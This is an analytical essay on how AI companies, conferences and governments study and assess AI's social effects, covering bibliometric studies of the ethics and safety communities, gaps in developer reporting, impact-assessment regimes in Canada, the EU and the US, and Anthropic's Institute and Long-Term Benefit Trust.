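Counting documents gives a better idea of how common research on AI's social effects is than looking at a few well-known projects, which can make it look more common than it is. Researchers have counted papers to find out whether people who study AI's social harms work with people who study its technical risks, and model reports to find out which effects developers test.

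### What the two communities write about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they took everything published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they expanded an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

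Software first picked out words that were much more common in one collection than in the other. One of the two researchers then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discussed, first using only the categories for each paper's own field and then using both fields' categories. An ethics paper that fitted a safety category counted as overlap.

Most of the differences between ethics and safety papers were predictable. Ethics papers mainly covered discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions, while safety papers more often covered badly specified systems, attacks on models and failures in unfamiliar conditions. Safety researchers almost never used participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help shape it. Ethics researchers had not adopted safety researchers' practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning to catch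 bad behaviour.

The two fields also shared many concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poorly documented training data and models that nobody can explain. They often worked on the same problem for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Both fields also put a lot of work into learning what people value and getting AI systems to follow it.

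Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of safety and ethics abstracts had grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers had become more like ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may have contributed, since these could be making all scientific prose more alike.

The study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh can't show how much joint work on AI safety and ethics exists, because it deliberately left out papers on "sociotechnical AI safety". They thought it unclear what the term meant in practice or how such work differed from other safety research. Their complaint is fair, but the excluded papers were the ones most likely to combine the two fields. The study also selected ethics papers by where they appeared and safety papers usually by who wrote them, so a paper on hacking chatbots would count as ethics if it appeared at FAccT.

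They also propose four ways in which the communities can deal with their disagreements:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. It can bring hidden assumptions into the open, but often turns into personal attacks.
- Disengagement means refusing to discuss the disagreement, for example by saying that one only does technical work.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing conferences or projects but dividing up the work, so that one group handles fairness, another handles alignment and nobody checks how the two interact.
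- Critical bridging means working together on shared problems while being open about the disagreements that remain.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last of these. They didn't count how often each occurs or test which works best, so the list is more useful as a vocabulary than as evidence. A company with separate teams for societal impacts and alignment could easily end up with compartmentalised coexistence while believing it had achieved bridging.

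### Who writes papers with whom

People can write about the same problems without working together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied collaboration directly by mapping who had written papers together.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on ethics or safety. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety and papers with only ethics keywords as ethics, which left 609 mixed papers. They then drew a co-authorship network, linking researchers who had written a paper together, and kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

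In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same community. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. This is good evidence that specialists mostly write with others in their own field.

The headline figure of 83.1 per cent is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because 51 per cent of the people in the network were "mixed", with papers that included keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These produce exactly 83.1 per cent if the calculation has no mixed category. The headline figure therefore seems either to leave out the mixed half of the network or to assign those people to one side.

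Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate one researcher from another. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. The share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 per cent, so part of the apparent gap between the fields may be due to ethics researchers being scattered.

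Roytburg and Miller call the links between the ethics and safety communities fragile because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between them. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. The whole network depends on a few prolific people, and the links between ethics and safety depend on them only slightly more than other links do.

A co-authorship network misses contact between people who read each other's work, argue at conferences or sit in the same office but don't publish together. It would not show, for example, that a social scientist had persuaded a safety team to change a test. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, journals and company reports, where AI companies publish much of their work on social effects.

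They trace the division to two complaints. Some ethics researchers think talk of unlikely catastrophes draws money and attention away from people who are already being harmed, and some engineers think calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. The network can't show whether either complaint keeps people apart. Different university departments and sources of funding might do that even without these complaints.

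Neither study measures contact with the people who make models more capable. An ethicist and a safety researcher could often write papers together without influencing the next model. Many ethics papers also aren't social research, because they propose mathematical definitions of fairness without studying people.

### The tests available in 2023

When Weidinger and colleagues proposed their three layers of evaluation, they also collected every safety evaluation they could find that had been used on generative AI systems by October 2023. Most tested a model's capabilities, and few examined how people interact with a model or how it affects wider society.

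Even the capability tests were narrow. Three-quarters of all evaluations examined only text, and none examined video. Of the 83 evaluations of how models represent different groups of people, 17 per cent concerned the association between occupations and gender. Religion, age, disability and social class got much less attention.

In a follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues searched more systematically and reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023. They found the same shortage, though studies of people and society were more common for some subjects, such as economic and environmental harm.

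They also explain how a narrow test can become a standard one. Two benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, check whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to, including when a sentence mentions a nurse or an engineer. Developers had little time to find a broader test, so they began using these benchmarks to measure social bias in general. Researchers then built new tests for image generators around the same link between gender and occupation. A developer can therefore report a good score for "bias" without having checked how its model treats older or disabled people.

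Rauh and colleagues think habit and access explain much of the emphasis on capabilities. AI researchers already know how to run automated benchmarks, and outsiders can often test a model's answers without seeing its training data or filters. Other disciplines already have methods for studying people, so a developer could hire specialists who know them.

Both counts include each evaluation once, whether every company uses it or nobody has used it since it was published. They therefore show which methods were available, not how often developers used them. They also predate the large trials of medical chatbots and AI tutors, so they are a baseline for 2023 rather than a description of the field now.

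### What developers report about their models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares 186 first-party reports from developers with 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. Each first-party report covers everything a developer published when it released a model, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts.

Sixteen volunteers scored the reports on seven subjects. A report got 0 if it didn't cover a subject and 1 for a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, such as a benchmark score, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly. When two volunteers scored the same item independently, they gave it the same score 85 per cent of the time.

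| Subject | Release reports that covered it | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

(One outside study can supply results for several models. The environmental and financial figures are generous, because a report counted if it merely listed hardware details from which a reader could estimate the cost.)

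The last row covers the pay and conditions of people who label training data or review harmful material, such as the Kenyan workers who read descriptions of abuse for OpenAI's filter. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06 per cent) mentioned such work. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they can't find out from its answers how many people labelled the data or what they earned. Energy use and training costs are similarly hard for outsiders to determine.

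First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average and third-party ones 2.64, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Release reports got a zero for every subject they left out, which was about two-thirds of the subjects, while outside studies were scored only on the subjects they covered. Reuel and colleagues had also found many of the outside studies by searching for papers on those subjects, and had kept only the peer-reviewed ones.

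Without the zeros, the average for release reports rises to about 1.7. Developers still explain their tests less fully than outsiders do, but the larger problem is how much they leave out.

### Less reporting on bias and the environment

Reporting on some subjects has become worse. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 out of 3 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The score for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter.

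Each average covers only a few models, four in the 2022 quarter and eleven in the last one. The averages also depend on which developers released models in those quarters. Many companies entered the field after 2022, and some reported nothing. xAI, for example, scored zero on every subject.

Established companies also began to report less, so new companies explain only part of the decline. Meta published detailed evaluations of bias with its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vague mentions with its latest release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. These companies had already shown they could do the work, so a lack of suitable methods is not a good explanation.

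Some results appear only after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results for it a year and a half later. Google took between six months and a year and a half to publish environmental figures for Gemini 2.0. Results this late can still help researchers, but by then customers have already chosen a model and the developer may have moved on to the next one.

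### Why developers leave things out

To learn the reasons, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. They describe the group as model developers, but two of the ten worked or studied at universities and one worked for a civil society organisation. Of the others, five worked for companies and two for non-profits.

One person at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that the company had played it down because of the political climate. Another said that the environment was a touchy subject and that companies preferred to publish nothing about it rather than look bad.

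Sensitive content got more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company or its customers. One of the academics said that businesses already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation, but that bias and unequal performance are harder to see that way.

Interviewees also gave practical reasons, including shortages of staff and good tests. Working out a model's environmental impact requires knowing where the data centre gets its electricity, and some computing providers won't even tell customers its postcode. These difficulties explain low scores for privacy and labour better than they explain why a company would stop reporting information it used to publish.

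In this research, the interviews come closest to showing whether evaluations influence decisions, and their findings aren't encouraging. If a company runs a test only when it expects the result to help sell the product, it will rarely find a reason to change its plans. However, another interviewee said that companies also run evaluations to decide how much risk to accept, and those evaluations could well affect a release.

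Ten people are too few to show how common any of these motives is. Reuel and colleagues found these people through their own contacts, and showed them charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation. People who have just seen a chart of a decline can usually think of a reason for it. Some of the answers were guesses about other companies.

### What a low score means

Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers gave about their tests, not how good the tests were or whether anyone acted on the results. A company could get a 3 for fully describing a poor benchmark, but would get a 0 if it ran an excellent test and kept the results private. They acknowledge that publicising gaps in reporting could encourage superficial compliance, and a developer could raise its score just by writing longer reports.

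The review of 186 reports left out effects on people and society that depend on how others use a model, such as changes in trust, inequality or employment, because the developer of a general model often doesn't know enough about each setting to assess them. This makes the reports easier to compare, but it excludes most of what a social scientist at an AI company would study.

Anthropic averaged 0.51, slightly below the industry average of 0.56 and well below Google's 1.30 and Meta's 1.18. It publishes a great deal of research on social effects, including the Economic Index and its interviews with Claude users, but none of that research could raise its score. Meta's environmental reporting, for which it averaged 2.75, raised its overall average considerably.

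These scores therefore shouldn't be used to rank companies' interest in society, but they are still useful for finding gaps in what companies disclose. Anthropic scored zero for both environmental impact and moderation labour, and research on how people use Claude would not reveal how much electricity it took to train the model or how much its data labellers were paid.

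## Required impact assessments and ethics reviews

One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell a product or if regulation forces them to. Conferences, funders and governments can require impact assessments. A requirement makes an assessment more likely, but it doesn't mean anyone will change a system because of it.

### How a formal assessment works

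Suppose a benefits office wants software that ranks applications by how likely they are to be fraudulent. A full assessment would have six steps.

1. Scoping: the assessors describe the decision that the software will influence and settle what counts as part of the system. This should include the clerk who reads the ranking as well as the model.
2. Naming the people affected: these include applicants and clerks, but also an applicant's children, who will never see the software.
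3. Estimating effects: the assessors ask how likely each harm is, how serious it would be, how long it would last and whether the office could reverse it. A month's delay might be a nuisance to one family and lead to another's eviction.
4. Choosing safeguards: the office might forbid clerks to refuse an application because of its ranking alone, and give applicants a quick way to appeal.
5. Deciding: somebody with authority approves the project, sends it back or drops it.
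6. Following up: the office checks how many honest applicants the software delayed, and repeats the assessment if the software or its use changes.

The first and fifth steps are the easiest to get wrong. If whoever sets the scope assumes that the office will buy the software, the assessors can't conclude that the office needs more clerks instead. And if the manager who wants the software also makes the decision, the other steps may have little effect.

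### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, introduced a very light requirement that every paper include a broader impact statement covering its possible good and bad consequences for society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, a 2021 analysis of a sample of these statements, notes that authors had little official guidance and were confused about how their statements would be judged.

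*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The shortest statements said only "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

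Authors also tended to dwell on the benefits. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative". As Ashurst and colleagues say, this is a crude measure, since an author may mention healthcare as a benefit without using any such word. They also cite a survey in which just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement, but 16 per cent had sought outside help, which is a decent result for a new rule with no penalty for a bad statement.

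These figures measure how much effort authors put into the statements. They can't show whether anyone changed a project, and authors had usually finished the research by the time they wrote a statement.

The conference dropped the compulsory section after a year because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. A checklist replaced it, with a question about negative social impacts and others on matters such as reproducibility. Any discussion of those impacts now had to fit within the page limit, so it competed with the results for space. By 2024, the checklist had a question covering both positive and negative impacts, according to the wording reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). Authors could answer that their work had no social impact if they explained why.

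NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) keeps the checklist compulsory and the separate section optional. The conference can also reject a paper that breaks its code of ethics, but it can't stop an author from posting the paper or releasing the model elsewhere.

### What authors do after an ethics objection

Reviewers at these conferences can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) tested whether a flag changes the research. It studied ICLR, another large AI conference, because ICLR publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

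They found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn, and matched 446 of these to a later public version. They then compared the two versions to see what the authors had done about the reviewer's concern.

| Change in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

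Only 17 per cent had therefore changed the research itself, for example by removing personal identifiers from data, introducing consent or adding a safety evaluation. In 25 cases the researchers also read the full exchange between authors and reviewers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often made concessions that they then left out of the next version.

The sample may make researchers' behaviour look worse than it is, because it leaves out those whose papers were accepted, who may have kept their promises, and any who abandoned a project because of a flag. Some of the flags were probably also mistaken, and researchers did nothing wrong if they ignored those. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that when NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same papers in 2021, one flagged 23 on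 ethical grounds and the other 22, but they agreed on only three.

Even so, most authors seem to have treated the objection as a problem with the paper. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview called peer review "really about an editorial process". Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences review ethics before researchers collect their data, and that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Disclosure would take little effort and would stop authors from escaping an objection just by submitting to another conference.

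### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's review takes place before the research begins. American universities have boards that protect study participants, but under federal rules, those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A team that trains a surveillance model on public photographs may not need a board's approval.

In 2020 Stanford began requiring a second review of applications for some of its AI grants (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). Applicants submit a statement of their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The funder selects proposals on merit and sends them to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panellists read each proposal and can accept the statement or ask for changes. The funder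 releases no money until the review is over. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the funder makes the final decision.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore added a second part to the statement, in which researchers must state a principle for reducing each risk and show how it affects their design.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a submission to the National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, by November 2024. The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80 per cent of projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61 per cent.

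Three cases show how much the results varied:

- A team building AI tutors had said that it wanted to help teachers rather than replace them. The panel asked what in the design would ensure this, and the team committed to building the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. It also promised to test the tutor with diverse groups of students.
- A team developing a sensor for stress at work worried that employers might use it to spy on staff. After two rounds of questions, it promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in all its papers. Other developers might copy those protections, but an employer could easily ignore them.
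- A team planning software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised, from an example on the form, that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted officials and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help, which led it to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

In a survey after the first year, 58 per cent of the researchers who replied said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67 per cent of those the panel had asked to respond. All who replied were willing to go through the review again. This surprised Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist and one of the founders, who told Stanford's humanities school that he had expected complaints about red tape.

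This is the best evidence here that a compulsory review can change research, but it is fairly weak. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 small projects replied, and the margin of error runs from 37 to 77 per cent. They were judging their own conduct, in a survey by the people who ran the review. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so they might have thought about the risks anyway. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these problems. I find the tutoring case more persuasive than the percentage because the exchange records a specific question and the design commitment that followed it, though it doesn't show whether the team kept that commitment.

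### Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

Since 2019, Canada has required federal institutions to assess software that makes or supports administrative decisions, meaning those that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The rule binds the department that uses the software but not a company that sells the department a model, although the company may have to supply information to win the contract.

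Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. They cover matters such as whether the department can reverse a decision, whom it consulted and how people can appeal. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels:

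- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent

If the project earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, which is 60 points, the department deducts 15 per cent from the risk score.

For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which puts it in level III. If its safeguards earn 60 points, its risk score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is level II, but with 59 points it stays in level III. The level determines what the department must do, including what kind of peer review it needs and how much people must be involved in decisions. A department that is one point short has a good reason to add a safeguard, or to describe an existing one more generously.

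The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. This is cautious for safeguards, because a department gets no credit for something it can't confirm. But for risks, a department that never investigated a possible harm could get the same score as one that investigated and found nothing.

Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch. They can't use the system until they have published the final version of the questionnaire. This rule can delay a launch, but no score automatically bans a system.

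*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the questionnaire for asking subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high, with no room to elaborate. As an example, it cites a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, which contained little about why the tool might go wrong. In November 2025 Canada published a register of AI systems in the federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that they describe the technology but mostly leave out the training, judgement and uncertainty involved in using it. The paper warns that such a register could become a "performative compliance exercise".

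The researchers studied the register, which is separate from the impact assessments, and didn't observe anyone using the systems. A department might train its staff well without mentioning it in the register. But someone whose application the government has refused would have trouble learning from the register how much a person was involved in the decision.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on organisations that use AI and companies that develop it. Article 27 requires some users of "high-risk" systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using them. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people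 will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. They then send the results to a regulator, but don't need its approval to go ahead.

This duty was originally set to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect that July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The December 2027 date applies to the uses covered by Article 27, so there is no record yet of whether these assessments change anything.

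The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties of their own under the EU's AI Act, and the EU published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to help them comply. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer that signs promises to identify its model's "systemic" risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. It also promises not to release the model if the risks are unacceptable. The Act allows the European Commission to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

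Of these rules, the code therefore bears most directly on a decision to release an advanced model. However, it requires every signatory to examine only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Social scientists would normally study only the last of these. Developers must also consider wider harms to society when they list the risks to examine, but they have more freedom to decide that none belongs on the list.

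### American frameworks and promises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It gives developers and users a common way to set responsibilities, describe a system's setting, measure risks and respond to them. Data & Society (2024) praised it for including affected communities, advocacy groups and people who study culture among those with a role. The framework is voluntary and cannot be used to stop a release.

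In 2024 NIST also started a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. It combines ordinary model tests and red teaming with field tests, in which people use an application much as they would in daily life. Together, these tests cover the first two layers of Weidinger and colleagues' framework. The first round was a pilot for companies that volunteered, so the programme helps develop methods but has no power over releases. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary risk framework.

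Social researchers also tried to influence NIST from within, through the consortium of outside organisations that advised its US AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023. Some members signed CDT's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), which asked NIST to keep a broad view of AI safety that included the full range of algorithmic harms. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) used the consortium as one of two case studies of how social research reaches policymakers. They found that "translating" findings into simpler language, as researchers are often told to do, was not enough, and that influence depended on building relationships with officials across differences in power.

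That fits the history of the Human Genome Project's social research programme, which published a great deal but had no reliable route to the people in charge. But influence based on relationships is fragile, because officials leave and priorities change. In 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety". The consortium could advise the institute but had no authority over any company's model.

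Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors will check. The commitments are voluntary, so a critical audit could embarrass a company but would not legally prevent a release.

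| Requirement | Whom it binds | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors | No, only presentation at the conference |
| Stanford's review | Applicants for certain grants | No, but it can hold up the money |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments that use a system | It can delay the department's launch |
| EU rights assessment | Certain users, from December 2027 | It can delay first use, but not the developer's release |
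| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| NIST framework and field tests | Nobody | No |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Not legally |

### Assessing a society instead of a model

All these procedures begin with a particular system or project. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with the country where people will use the system. A model that is moderately good at hacking would get the same score on a capability evaluation in any country, but it is more dangerous in one whose hospitals run old, unprotected software than in one that fixes weaknesses within days.

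The framework groups its measurements under three headings:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more serious. For cyberattacks, this includes how heavily a country relies on digital services.
- Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover straight after a shock. It might depend on the number of security specialists or, in a biological attack, on stocks of medicine.
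- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term efforts to reduce the risk, such as training more specialists or checking who orders synthetic DNA.

An assessor chooses a risk, picks measurable indicators for each heading and fills them in from public statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement. Some indicators are only rough stand-ins, such as using the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a code-sharing website, to represent its supply of cybersecurity professionals.

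Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practices across government. They didn't attempt an overall score in this first exercise. Their main difficulty was the lack of a standard for how much resilience is enough, which made it hard to judge whether Australia was well prepared. They also struggled to find recent data, and no index of national cybersecurity was detailed enough for their needs.

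The framework's designers suggest that governments could use the results to decide what to fund, and that developers could adjust their safeguards to how well prepared each country is. The first use seems more promising. Attacks cross borders, so a developer that relaxed its safeguards in a well-defended country might help someone there attack a poorly defended one. The framework is a non-binding proposal that has had one trial run, and it doesn't yet cover slower harms such as emotional dependence or the loss of skills, though its designers would like to add them.

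### Do assessments become paperwork?

The worry that assessments turn into paperwork is older than these rules. A British research funder once required nanoscience applicants to submit a register of their project's risks. Most applicants listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). People who want a grant have little reason to say that their work might be dangerous. Even the founders of Stanford's review warn that compliance with regulation can become just for show.

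Stanford's applicants also wanted money, yet some of them committed to design changes, probably in part because panellists read their answers and asked follow-up questions. A team could write on a form that its tutor would help teachers, but it had to explain how when a panellist asked. NeurIPS authors seldom faced such questions about their statements. Timing probably mattered too, since the tutoring team had not yet built anything. The British geoengineering project SPICE had both advantages, because its panel could ask for more work before the trial went ahead.

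The critics are therefore right about forms that nobody challenges, but their argument is weaker against reviewers who can ask questions and withhold something the applicant wants. Such reviews are expensive, though. David Magnus, another founder of the Stanford panel, called scaling it up the biggest challenge, and the panel had dealt with only a few dozen proposals. Canada's questionnaire is much cheaper to run across a whole government.

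None of the design changes described here involved a frontier model. An AI company has a stronger reason than a Stanford team to argue that its risks are acceptable, because it may lose customers to a competitor if it delays a release, whereas a team that answers the review badly may lose a grant. Under the EU code, the company itself judges whether its risks are acceptable, although the AI Office can question that judgement afterwards.

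Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the two assessments that Canadian departments already do for each system, one at the start of design and one just before launch. The comparison would show which risks the departments reduced in between, but the government requires them to publish only the second assessment.

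## How AI companies organise the two kinds of research

Stanford's reviewers could hold up a grant until a team answered their questions. Social researchers at an AI company work for the people who want to release the model, so their influence depends on how their findings reach those people. Companies have six main ways to connect social research with work on more capable models:

- Shared staff and access: social researchers work alongside the people who build the model and can test it before release.
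- Training: developers change what the model learns because of a finding. If users trust wrong answers that sound certain, for example, trainers can reward answers that admit doubt.
- Release rules: the company decides in advance that a certain result will delay a launch or require extra safeguards.
- Advice to a governing body: researchers report to a board or to trustees as well as to the managers who want to launch.
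- Publication: people outside the company use the findings to prepare for a model's effects, or to criticise it.
- Outside grants: the company pays independent researchers, who are freer to object but usually can't see unreleased models.

Of the six links, only a release rule commits the company to act on a result. A company with the other five could still ignore all of its researchers' findings.

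### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026, Anthropic combined three of its research teams into the Anthropic Institute. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the company's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that the institute had around 30 people. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute.

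In an early attempt to connect social research directly with capability research, Anthropic hired Zoë Hitzig to link its economics research to model training and development. She had studied AI's social and economic impacts at OpenAI. The announcement of her hiring described the job, so it can't show whether the link works.

In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) set out four areas of research:

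- Economic diffusion covers who adopts AI and what happens to their work. One question is how people will become experts if AI does the junior tasks they used to learn from. Another is whether AI companies and governments could slow adoption in particular industries, much as central banks use interest rates to restrain inflation.
- Threats and resilience covers dangerous uses and society's defences. The researchers ask whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether companies and governments need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.
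- "AI systems in the wild" covers effects on people and institutions, such as what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models.
- AI-driven R&D covers the use of AI in research, including research on AI itself. The Institute wants to design a "fire drill" that tests how company leaders, boards and governments would respond if AI suddenly began improving itself very quickly.

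The fire drill would be especially useful because it could show whether a warning reaches the people who can act on it. Most of the other questions are about the world outside the company.

Anthropic promises that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" and gives two examples. The first is sharing data that the company would otherwise have kept private, such as the Economic Index. This is a decision about publication and need not change Claude. The second is changing how it releases technology because of the Institute's analysis of cyber threats. Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

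That model belonged to a class called Mythos. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, only a small group working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay.

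This is Anthropic's clearest example of an assessment changing a release. The assessment seems to have combined a capability evaluation, which showed that the models could find serious flaws, with a judgement about who needed time to fix them. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good at exploiting such flaws, so the defenders' head start was useful but short.

The decision is weaker evidence for the Institute itself, because Anthropic already had the models and the Frontier Red Team before it founded the Institute. We also can't learn much from it about the economists and social scientists, whose research rarely produces a result as clear as a working attack on a web browser.

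Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, hopes to give economics a similar influence. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that his team wants to find out whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though he said he didn't know if this was possible. When the economist Jason Furman asked how he would classify a model that replaced Furman's research assistant, McCrory said it would augment Furman and displace the assistant. A developer would therefore need to decide whose work to protect before training a model to protect it. McCrory also said Anthropic shouldn't make such choices alone.

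### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its stated mission alongside returns to shareholders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to help it balance the two. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value. These shares let it elect a growing number of the seven directors, and eventually a majority. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, particularly those about AI's risks and effects on society.

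The Institute developed its research agenda with the Trust, and Anthropic expects its work to become an important source of information for the trustees. Social researchers might therefore be able to get bad news to the trustees even if a manager doesn't want to hear it.

The trustees' strongest power is over who sits on the board. If the Institute found that a new model made users dangerously dependent, the trustees could advise against releasing it. To block the release, they would have to rely on the directors they had elected or replace them, which could take too long if the launch were a week away.

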